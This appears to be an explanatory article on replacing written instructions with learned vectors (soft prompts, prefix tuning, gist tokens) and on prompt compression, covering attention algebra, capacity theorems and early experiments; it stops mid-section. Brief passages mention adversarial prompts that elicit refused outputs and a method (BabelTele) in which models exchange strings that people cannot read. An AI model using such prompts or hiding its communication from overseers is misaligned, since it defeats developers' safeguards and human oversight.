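# Learned Vectors in Place of Written Instructions: Soft Prompts, Gist Tokens and Prompt Compression

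## Giving a language model instructions as words or as learned vectors

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a piece of text. It produces text by picking a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. People steer a model mostly through the text they write to it, called a prompt. Chat products usually place another text, the system prompt, before anything the user types. System prompts can be long. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words.

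A language model first converts words into lists of numbers, called vectors, so a developer can also steer it by supplying vectors directly. A few vectors can replace an instruction or even a document. Some come from an optimization procedure, and others from a second network that has processed the text. A soft prompt is one or more learned vectors placed in the model's input where the vectors for words would otherwise go. An ordinary written instruction is a text prompt, which the papers call a "hard" or "discrete" prompt.

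Replacing written instructions with learned vectors can save computation and memory, but nobody can read the vectors. This raises the questions of how much text a few vectors can replace, why they so rarely correspond to words, and what people lose when they cannot read the instruction that governs a model's behaviour.

### From a sentence to the next word

When the instruction "Answer in Spanish" comes before a user's question, the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number in that list. In an example from an earlier draft chapter of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" might become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. "Answer in Spanish" would probably become three such numbers.

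The network uses the numbers only to look up rows in a table called the embedding matrix. The table has one row for each entry in the vocabulary, and each row is a list of *d* numbers, the token's embedding. In the first transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, *d* was 512; in LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model used in several of the compression experiments, it is 4,096. After the lookup, the rest of the network works only with the three lists of numbers and information about their order.

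These lists pass upwards through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. Most of what a layer does, it does to each token separately. Tokens affect one another in a single step, attention, which *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes as the only operation that makes them interdependent. For each token, the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token *i* with the keys of all tokens up to and including *i*, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

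$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields positive weights. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Actual models run many copies of this computation in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices. If the instruction works, the tokens of the answer put weight on the keys of "in Spanish" in one or more layers, either directly or through tokens in between, and the matching values push the output towards Spanish words.

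The attention formula for the newest token uses only that token's query, but it uses the keys and values of every earlier token. In a model that works from left to right, those earlier keys and values never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again for each new token, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, calculate that the cache takes up 1.05 megabytes per token for LLaMA-7B at 32-bit precision, so a prompt of a thousand tokens takes up about a gigabyte. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and on long texts it becomes the main use of memory, according to *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026).

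The cache also matters because, once the model has processed "Answer in Spanish", those three words can influence what follows only through the keys and values they left in the cache. Any keys and values with the same effect can replace them, even if they didn't come from words or take up a different number of positions.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a vocabulary reduced to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

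### Where learned vectors can enter

The earliest place to add learned vectors is just after the embedding table lookup. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced this method under the name "prompt tuning". It puts a matrix of *p* learned rows, with *d* numbers each, in front of the embeddings of the user's text, and the model processes all the rows as if they had come from the table.

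In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) learn keys and values directly at every layer of the model, as though extra tokens, which they call "virtual tokens", came before the input.

Gist tokens are another way to replace a written instruction. Mu and colleagues add a special token after the instruction and train the model with later tokens blocked from attending to the instruction itself, so the keys and values on the special token learn to carry the instruction's content. A new instruction then needs only one pass through the model and no new training.

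A context autoencoder also computes its vectors from a text, usually a longer one. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains an encoder that turns a passage into a few "memory slots", which the original model takes as input instead of the passage.

| Method | What stands in for the words | Where the vectors come from | Does training change the model that uses them? |
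|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Vectors at the input layer | Gradient descent, separately for each task | No |
| Prefix tuning | Keys and values at every layer | Gradient descent, separately for each task | No |
| Gist tokens | Keys and values at every layer | One pass of a trained model over the text | Yes, once for all instructions |
| Context autoencoder (Ge and colleagues) | Vectors at the input layer | One pass of a trained encoder over the text | No, only the encoder |

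The table omits a difference in size. In LLaMA-7B, one vector at the input layer consists of 4,096 numbers. One prefix position or gist token consists of a key and a value in each of 32 layers, for a total of 262,144 numbers, or 64 times as many. Papers of both kinds nevertheless describe compressing a prompt "into one token".

### How a vector can learn while the model stays fixed

A frozen model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers fixed during its original training, do not change while somebody looks for a good vector. Only the vector moves. The procedure is gradient descent, the same one that trains the model in the first place. The developer starts from some vector, random or copied from the embedding of a real word, runs the frozen model on a batch of examples and measures how bad the output is with a single number, the loss *L*. Calculus then gives, for each number in the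 vector, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The program computes this by working backwards through the frozen layers (backpropagation), and moves every number a little the other way:

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}$$

*P* is the soft prompt, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After thousands of repetitions the loss stops falling, and the developer saves *P* as a small file. Lester and colleagues point out that a five-vector soft prompt for the largest version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, holds 20,480 numbers.

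Gradient descent does not work directly on words, because no word in the vocabulary lies a hundredth of the way from "Spanish" to "French". A search for the best text prompt has to try whole tokens, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the prompt's length. Soft prompts avoid this problem because, as the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) notes, their vectors do not have to be the embeddings of real words. The vocabulary supplies tens of thousands of points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a learned vector can end up anywhere between or beyond them, since nothing in the procedure pulls it back towards a word. This is most of the reason to expect vectors that people cannot read, although a readable vector of equal quality might still lie nearby.

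What the vector learns depends on the loss, and two losses account for most of the work on soft prompts. Cross-entropy loss applies when the right answer is known. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p(\text{correct next token})$$

Training averages this loss over all tokens of the answer. In the four-word example, if "all" is correct, its probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82 (using natural logarithms). A soft prompt that raised the probability to 0.88 would reduce the loss to 0.13, and a probability of 1 would reduce it to zero. The other three words affect the loss only by taking probability away from "all".

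The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, needs no right answer. It measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Let *p* be the model's probabilities with the text prompt in place and *q* its probabilities with the vectors instead:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\, \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions agree on every token. If the text prompt yields the four probabilities above and the vectors yield 0.25 for each word, the divergence is 0.17. Each term is weighted by *p*, so the divergence rises most when the vectors make a token unlikely that the text had made likely, and much less when the error is on a token the text had already made improbable. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) minimized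 this divergence to make a soft prompt imitate one given text, which is a form of distillation.

### Vectors for a task and vectors for a text

The two losses tend to serve different purposes, though the literature often conflates them. For example, a developer who wants answers in Spanish can collect several thousand questions with good Spanish answers and train a soft prompt by cross-entropy until the frozen model assigns those answers high probability. The resulting vectors encode whatever the examples have in common, rather than the meaning of a particular written instruction. That will include the language, but it may also include the answers' length, their politeness, or a preference for Mexican over Castilian vocabulary that nobody noticed in the data.

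The other way starts from a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", and looks for vectors that have the same effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers can then compare the vectors with the original sentence, asking how closely the behaviour matches, whether the sentence can be recovered from the vectors, and which details were lost. These questions have no clear meaning for vectors trained on examples, because there is no original sentence to compare them with. The only standard is how well the model performs the task, and researchers can't tell from a high score what else the vectors convey.

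Shared vocabulary makes it hard to tell trained task vectors from compressed instructions. Lester and colleagues write that a soft prompt can "condense the signal from a full labeled dataset", but this means condensing a set of examples, not an instruction. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), uses "soft prompt" both for trained task vectors and for the output of encoders such as that of Ge and colleagues. Mu and colleagues draw the distinction more sharply than most, noting that prompt tuning and prefix tuning require a new dataset of inputs and outputs for each task, whereas gist tokens require only the instruction. The choice of loss does not reliably separate the two methods, because an encoder can also be trained with cross-entropy, using the original text or a good response to it as the correct answer, as Ge and colleagues do.

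A compression ratio applies only to vectors that stand for a text. Li and colleagues define it as the number of original tokens divided by the number of compression tokens. In an example from Ge and colleagues, an encoder turns a passage of 2,572 characters, or 512 tokens, into 128 slots, a ratio of 4. The ratio compares the number of positions used in the model's input, which affects how much computation attention needs, but it does not measure information. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so "compressing" a short instruction into a vector usually makes it larger on disk. A ratio also means little without a statement of what the model could still do after compression, and the tests of this vary widely.

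Other methods shorten a prompt but keep it as text. Some prune it. Selective Context deletes phrases that a language model finds easy to predict, and LLMLingua prunes individual tokens in a similar way, using a small model such as GPT-2. Others rewrite the prompt, as Nano-Capsulator does with a model trained to write a brief paraphrase. Both kinds produce output that works in any model that accepts text, whereas soft prompts usually work only with the model they were trained for and, as *IterCOMP* (2026) notes, must be retrained when that model is updated. *EffComp* (2026), which selects whole sentences, keeps the prompt as text so that people can read it and different models can use it. However, compressed text is not always readable. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) presents BabelTele, a method in which models write compact strings that other models can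 interpret but people cannot.

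## What theory says a few vectors can hold and change

### Counting positions and counting bits

A compressed instruction usually takes up more memory than the text it replaces. In LLaMA-7B, Mu and colleagues replace instructions of about 26 tokens with a single gist token. The model's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so storing one token of text takes at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits, and 26 tokens take about 389 bits, or 49 bytes. The gist token, like any other token in the model's cache, takes up 1.05 megabytes at 32-bit precision, more than 20,000 times as much as the text.

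The two sizes are much closer when the text is long and the vector enters only at the input layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. A document of 3,000 tokens takes at most 3,000 × 16.97, or about 51,000 bits, while a single embedding at 16 bits per number takes 65,536. Even a compression ratio of 3,000 would therefore increase the amount of data. The two sizes become equal at about 3,860 tokens. The figure for the text assumes that all tokens are equally likely, but real prose is predictable, and a good file compressor would need fewer bits. The figure for the vector is the memory its numbers take up, and the amount of text that a model can recover from one vector is smaller, as later experiments show.

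These methods do save positions. Models accept a limited number of them, so a shorter prompt leaves more room for other text. Each position also adds to the key-value cache. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads. At 16 bits per number, one token takes up 2 bytes × 2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. The cache for the 3,000-token document is then 375 MiB. If one vector could replace the document, the cache would be 128 KiB.

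How much computation a gist token saves depends on whether the developer already caches the instruction. Mu and colleagues measured single steps of LLaMA-7B with a short instruction. Compared with processing the instruction afresh each time, a stored gist token cut the arithmetic by 40% and the running time by 6.8%. But most developers already cache the instruction's keys and values, and compared with that, the gist token saved only 0.11% of the arithmetic and 1% of the time. The saving is small because most of the work in a step goes into processing the new token, and even a cache of 2,000 tokens adds only about 10% to the computation. For short instructions, the main gain is in storage, since the same memory can hold up to 26 times as many cached prompts.

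### How many behaviours one vector can select

All those bits are useful only if different vectors make the model do different things. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a transformer can be this sensitive. If the model always picks the most probable next token, a one-token prompt can produce at most *V* different outputs, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer that can produce any of the $V^N$ sequences of *N* tokens when the prompt is a single vector instead. The vector has *N* entries, one for each output token, and each entry is that token's number in the vocabulary, minus one, divided by *V*.

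Their second construction answers a one-token question with a one-token reply. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign replies to questions, which is 256 when $V = 4$. A one-token text prompt can select at most four of those 256 assignments, whereas one suitable vector can select any of them. In both constructions the vector is a lookup table, and the authors designed the weights to read entries from it.

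They also tested LLaMA-7B, an ordinary trained model. Prompting it with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn produced 24,426 different completions. Varying a single vector produced 46,812 different ten-token sequences, in a search that wasn't exhaustive. So a single vector can produce outputs that no single token does, though this search found only about twice as many outputs as the tokens produced.

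In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding limit for text prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers using text prompts whose length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. Simple counting makes this plausible. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ prompts of *n* tokens but $V^N$ ways to give one-token answers to *N* questions, so when *N* is larger than *n*, most sets of answers have no prompt of that length.

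This distinguishes text prompts from soft prompts less sharply than Yu and colleagues suggest. Earlier proofs had shown that soft prompts can make a transformer memorize any finite dataset, but *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to do this grows exponentially with input size and required precision. Yu and colleagues exclude text prompts of such lengths from the start. The counting argument also applies to vectors once a computer rounds their entries, because each position then has a finite capacity. In Llama-3.1-8B, a soft-prompt position has at most 65,536 bits to distinguish one behaviour from another, while a text position has 17.

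The search for a good text prompt, which has to try whole tokens, is also computationally hard. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any text prompt of polynomial length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question with a single answer, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out writing good instructions. Gradient descent on a soft prompt is not guaranteed to find the best one either.

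### What a prefix does inside an attention layer

The lookup-table constructions depend on weights designed for the purpose. In a pretrained model, a prefix can do much less, and Petrov and colleagues show why with a few lines of algebra.

Take one attention head and write $e_{ij} = \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})$ for the exponentiated score between positions *i* and *j*. Without a prefix, position *i* gives position *j* the weight $\alpha_{ij} = e_{ij} / \sum_{r=1}^{i} e_{ir}$. Now add a prefix of one vector at position 0, with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$. This puts one more term in the denominator and changes none of the numerators. If $\beta_i$ is the share of attention that position *i* now gives to the prefix, then

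$$\beta_i = \frac{e_{i0}}{e_{i0} + \sum_{r=1}^{i} e_{ir}}, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{e_{i0} + \sum_{r=1}^{i} e_{ir}} = (1-\beta_i)\,\alpha_{ij}.$$

The prefix scales down every attention weight on the text by the same factor. If a word's attention weights on three other words were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a prefix that takes half of the attention reduces them to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first of the three still gets twice as much attention as the second and six times as much as the third, and no prefix can change these ratios.

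The output of the head is the weighted sum of the values, so it becomes

$$a'_i = \beta_i\, v_0 + (1-\beta_i)\, a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the output without the prefix. The prefix pulls the output towards one constant vector, $v_0$. The text determines how strong the pull is, through $\beta_i$, but has no influence on its direction.

A longer prefix is more flexible. With *n* vectors, the pull is towards a mixture of *n* values, and the mixture can vary with the text. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes made little use of this flexibility, because attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suspect that two requirements conflict, since in their formulation the same learned vector has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that points in a useful direction.

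Retraining the model's weights has no such restriction. It changes the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it can reverse which of two words gets more of a head's attention.

Written instructions are under the same restriction as prefixes. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, made of the embeddings of its words, and every soft prompt produces keys and values at each layer that a prefix could supply directly. Prefix tuning is therefore the most powerful of the three, and its limits also apply to soft prompts and written instructions in the same position. The algebra distinguishes changing the weights from adding anything in front of the text, but it gives no reason to prefer words to vectors.

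The result is exact for the first layer, where the prefix has not yet affected the vectors that represent the text. Later layers receive inputs that the prefix has already shifted. To see what follows, Petrov and colleagues connect two attention layers directly, leaving out the other operations that normally come between them. Let *H* be the second layer's query and key matrices multiplied together. The score between positions *i* and *j* in that layer is then, apart from the constant $1/\sqrt{d_k}$,

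$$(1-\beta_i)(1-\beta_j)\,a_i^{\top} H a_j + (1-\beta_i)\beta_j\, a_i^{\top} H v_0 + \beta_i(1-\beta_j)\, v_0^{\top} H a_j + \beta_i\beta_j\, v_0^{\top} H v_0.$$

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The other three are new, so a prefix can change the attention pattern in the next layer. For example, it could make all positions attend more to a certain kind of word. But only the first term multiplies the content of one position by the content of the other, and a prefix can't change the rule for that multiplication, *H*, although retraining can.

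### Bringing out a skill and teaching a new one

Petrov and colleagues infer that a prefix can bring out a skill the model already has, but will not easily add a skill that requires new patterns of attention. They tested this on very small transformers, where they controlled everything the model had learned.

A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order, and sorted 91% of test sequences without error. Its head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. After all its weights were retrained on descending order, the model was right 85% of the time. Training a one-vector prefix for descending order instead scored 0%, because the head still attended to the smallest digits first.

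Another model learned four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so it chose each about equally often. Training a separate prefix for each task raised accuracy on that task from around 25% to between 90% and 98%. The attention layer probably computes material for all four answers in parallel, and the constant shift added by the prefix makes the next stage of the network favour one of them. The model's internal activations formed a separate cluster for each prefix, which supports this explanation.

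A deeper model trained on the same four tasks was then tested on two new ones. With a prefix of ten vectors, it scored 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, which combines two familiar skills. It scored 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, which requires finding matching digits and counting them.

The failure came from where a prefix's trainable numbers are in the network, not from how few there are. Petrov and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. They gave LoRA exactly as many trainable numbers as a prefix of 12 vectors. LoRA learned the counting task to 92% accuracy, while the prefix scored 0%.

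A different line of theory leads to a similar conclusion. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a range of possible tasks, weighted by how common they were in training, and narrows them down using its input, including the prompt, as evidence. For example, if a network is trained to predict the tosses of many coins, some fair and some biased, a prompt of mostly heads makes it predict as if the coin is biased towards heads. But no prompt can make the network predict like a kind of coin that had zero probability at the start, because evidence only shifts probability among the kinds that had some. Genewein and colleagues derive conditions under which a prompt can make the predictor optimal for a task, and conclude that some limits of prompting can only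 be overcome by changing the network's weights.

The implications for large models are less clear. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits apply to models trained on very large datasets. Such models learn many skills that prefixes could select and combine. They suggest that a failed prefix is a sign that the model lacks some necessary skill, but unless researchers can find out in another way which skills a model has, any failure will seem to confirm the theory. The toy experiments avoid this problem because the list of skills was known in advance.

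If the account holds for large models, it matters for safety. Petrov and colleagues point out that some adversarial prompts get models to produce what their developers trained them to refuse. On their theory, a prompt can't have taught the model to do this, so the training must have hidden the ability without removing it. The same reasoning would apply to a soft prompt.

### A transformer built to be steered

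A few months later, the same researchers published a theorem that seems to contradict their earlier result. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a prefix can make one attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired. They chose the weights of the title's "pretrained" transformer to suit the proof, then kept them fixed and varied only the prefix.

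The construction works by interpolation. Pick *N* points $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ spread over the sphere, and let $y_k$ be the output wanted at $p_k$. Each prefix vector stores one point in some of its entries and the matching output in others. For an input *x*, the head computes

$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k}\, y_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k}}.$$

Points close to *x* get the most weight, so the result is an average of the outputs stored nearby. A larger λ makes the average more local, and more points make it more accurate. The inputs have to lie on a sphere because a dot product measures closeness only between vectors of equal length. Modern transformers already meet this condition, since their normalization step puts internal vectors on a sphere.

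This is consistent with the algebra of the previous theorem, because the output is still a mixture of the prefix's values. A single prefix vector contributes only one value to the mixture, but a very large number of them, with weights that let the input choose among them, can approximate any function. However, the head computes this function on one position at a time. To approximate functions of a whole sequence, Petrov and colleagues build a transformer whose depth grows with the length of the sequence and whose fixed weights combine the positions. They suggest that real models may divide the work in the same way, which could explain why prefixes succeed at some tasks and fail at others.

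The prefix can also be extremely long. For a sphere of dimension *m*, where *m* is at least 8, the prefix length that the proof guarantees is sufficient grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where ε is the permitted error. At *m* = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by $2^{378}$, a number with 114 digits. A shorter prefix might be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

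Both theorems can hold because they are about different transformers. Under the universality theorem, there is a transformer that can approximate any function in the class, given the right prefix. The limits apply to a transformer that already exists, for which no prefix will work for some functions. An extreme case from the earlier paper is a network with a layer whose weights are all zero, so no information about the input gets through and no prefix can help. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, had already proved results of both kinds. They showed that there is a transformer that can approximate any function whose output changes at a bounded rate, given a suitable soft prompt. They also showed that for a given single layer, there are datasets that no soft prompt, however long, can make it memorize.

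Universality does not require vectors. According to *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025), a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt, just as a general-purpose computer can if it gets the right program. Training on varied text and instructions may well bring a language model closer to this, but none of these theorems measures how close, so the limits of a particular model have to be found by experiment.

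### The best possible compression of a text prompt

The theorems so far concern what a prompt can make a model do. Compression raises the narrower question of how much worse a model's answers must get when a long prompt is shortened. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) adapt rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, to find the best achievable trade-off between prompt length and answer quality.

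A compressor turns a prompt *X* into a shorter prompt *M*. The model then receives *M* together with a question *Q*, and the correct answer is *Y*. The rate is the average fraction of the length that remains, and the distortion is the average error in the answers:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{len}(M)}{\mathrm{len}(X)}\right], \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(Y, \mathrm{LLM}(M,Q)\big)\big].$$

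For a single prompt, a compression ratio of 4 is a rate of 0.25. The error measure *d* can be the negative log probability of the correct answer, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The distortion depends only on how well the model answers, so *M* doesn't have to resemble *X* or make sense to a reader. The distortion-rate function $D^*(R)$ is the lowest distortion that any compressor can achieve at rate *R*.

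In textbook rate-distortion problems, the engineer designs both the compressor and the decompressor. In prompt compression, the decompressor is a fixed language model, so the only choice is how often to turn each prompt into each possible shorter one. Average length and average distortion are both linear in those frequencies, so finding the optimum is a linear program. For all but very short prompts, there are far too many candidates to solve it directly. Nagle and colleagues therefore solve an equivalent problem, in which each candidate for a given prompt is a point on a graph of length against distortion and only the points along the lower-left edge matter.

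Even so, they could compute the exact optimum only for tiny prompts, which were strings of four to ten zeros and ones. The seven questions included how many ones a string contains, whether that number is odd or even, and whether the string is a palindrome. These strings show why a compressor benefits from knowing the question. Take 1110000011, which has five ones. If the question is whether the number of ones is odd or even, the compressor can send just 1, which gives the same answer. If the question is how many ones there are, it can send 11111. For the palindrome question, 10 is enough. A compressor that doesn't know the question has to keep much more of the string, because its output must work for all seven.

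The measurements agreed with this. Most existing compression methods fell far short of the optimum. LLMLingua-2 did better once Nagle and colleagues gave it access to the question. Their variant, Adaptive QuerySelect, also varies the length of the compressed prompt, giving hard questions more tokens than easy ones. It was the only method to beat the best possible compressor that works without the question.

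A compressor that uses the question has to run again for each new question. A company that wants to compress its system prompt once and store the result for millions of users can't use this kind of compressor, because it has to compress the prompt before any of them has asked anything.

Nagle and colleagues study only compressed text. They exclude soft prompts because companies that sell access to a model typically accept text and not vectors, and because their method needs a finite list of shorter token sequences to choose from. Their rate, like a compression ratio, counts only positions, so we would learn little about vectors from it. For related reasons, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, test their compressor only against others that produce text, and warn that soft-prompt ratios are not directly comparable with their results. The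 point about questions does apply to vectors, because the best compressor that sees the question can always ignore it, and so does at least as well as the best one that doesn't see it. Mu and colleagues compute gist tokens from the instruction alone, so the same tokens have to serve every input that may follow.

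## Experiments with vectors trained on examples of one task

Prefix tuning and prompt tuning both date from 2021, and both fit vectors to labelled examples of a single task. They share a training objective. For every example with an input *x* and a correct output *y*, the program adjusts the vectors *P* to raise the probability that the frozen model gives to *y*:

$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{i}\ \log p_{\phi}\big(y_i \mid P,\, x,\, y_{<i}\big)$$

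Here φ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed, and $y_i$ is the *i*-th token of the correct output. The sum is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Fine-tuning, the standard way to adapt a model to a task, maximizes the same sum without *P* by changing φ. It produces a separate copy of the whole model for each task, whereas learned vectors add one small file per task. Researchers therefore compared the vectors mainly with fine-tuning and only briefly with written prompts.

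### Prefix tuning on tables and news articles

Li and Liang trained prefixes for GPT-2 Medium, an early language model with 345 million weights, to turn small tables into sentences. Given "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", the model should write "Starbucks serves coffee." They used three datasets: E2E, with about 50,000 examples about restaurants; WebNLG, with 22,000 examples on 14 kinds of subject; and DART, with 82,000 examples on any subject. They also trained prefixes for BART, another early transformer, to summarize the 225,000 BBC articles in the XSUM dataset.

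A prefix for the table tasks held 250,000 or 500,000 numbers, roughly 0.1% of the model's size. Training these numbers directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. Li and Liang instead learned a smaller list of 512 numbers for each prefix position and a feed-forward network that expanded each list into the keys and values for all layers. After training, they discarded the network and kept only its output.

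The table below compares the results with fine-tuning. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much wording a model's output shares with human-written reference texts, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Measure | Fine-tuning | Prefix tuning (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | BLEU | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| WebNLG, subjects that occur in training | BLEU | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| WebNLG, new subjects | BLEU | 27.7 | 45.6 |
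| DART | BLEU | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| XSUM | ROUGE-L | 37.25 | 35.05 |

Prefix tuning did best on new subjects, but its 18-point lead over fine-tuning is partly due to how badly the fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium did there. With GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning scored 43.1 on new subjects and the prefix scored 47.7. Li and Liang suggest that leaving the weights unchanged preserves general abilities from the original training, though they call the reason an open question. Prefixes also did better when data was scarce, leading by an average of 2.9 BLEU points with 50 to 500 training examples. The lead shrank as the number of examples increased.

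The prefix fell 2.2 points behind on summaries, and making it twenty times larger only reduced the gap to 1.2 points. The articles were 17 times as long as the tables, and summarizing them requires the model to decide what matters.

Li and Liang also tested adapters, which are small trainable layers placed between the layers of the frozen model. Adapters with about as many trainable numbers as a prefix scored 4.1 BLEU points lower on average. But on Petrov and colleagues' counting task, changing the weights worked and a prefix did not. Both results fit Petrov and colleagues' theory. GPT-2 can already write fluent sentences about restaurants, so a prefix may only have to bring out that skill, whereas the small transformer had never learned to count.

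When Li and Liang trained vectors at the input layer only, the E2E score fell from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors and to 48.1 with one. Longer prefixes helped up to about 10 positions for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling while the test scores dropped slightly, which is a sign of overfitting. When examples were few, prefixes that started from the model's own activations for real words did much better than those that started from random numbers. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than "elephant" or "divide", but even "elephant" beat a random start. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with the kind of values the model normally produces, rather than from the words' meanings.

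### Prompt tuning and the size of the model

Vectors at the input layer alone did poorly in GPT-2, but Lester and colleagues found that they do well in much larger models. The researchers tested five sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion weights, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. Their standard soft prompt had 100 vectors, or 409,600 trainable numbers for the largest model, T5-XXL. They trained it for 30,000 steps.

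Prompt tuning performed much worse than fine-tuning on the smaller models. The gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights, even against a model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. Soft prompts for T5-XXL averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE. *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 63.1 for T5-Base, which has 220 million weights, with the same number of training steps.

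Larger models were also less sensitive to how the soft prompt was set up. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to methods that train few parameters, performance stopped improving at 20 vectors for T5-Large (770 million weights) and at 5 for T5-XL (3 billion). T5-XXL did well with a single vector. Lester and colleagues tried starting the vectors from random numbers, embeddings of common words, and embeddings of the task's possible answers, such as "true" and "false". The answer embeddings worked best in small models, but the choice made no difference in T5-XXL.

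Most of these models needed extra training before soft prompts could steer them. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text, and its outputs during that training always began with a special marker. Fine-tuning easily stops the model from producing this marker, but a soft prompt often could not. On many tasks the three middle sizes never learned to output one of the permitted answers and scored zero. Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 on ordinary text continuation for up to 100,000 more steps, a tenth of the length of its original training, before freezing its weights. T5-XXL worked well even without this extra training. These results suggest that how a frozen model was trained can matter as much as the vectors.

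Prompts trained for the same task also differ from one another. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts per task for T5-XXL and combined their answers by voting. The combined answers scored 91.3, compared with 90.5 for the average prompt, so the five prompts must have led to partly different mistakes.

### Comparisons with written prompts

Lester and colleagues also compared their soft prompts with published results for GPT-3, which OpenAI had tested with written prompts containing a task description, several worked examples, or both. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE. T5-Large with a soft prompt scored higher, although GPT-3 is more than 220 times as large.

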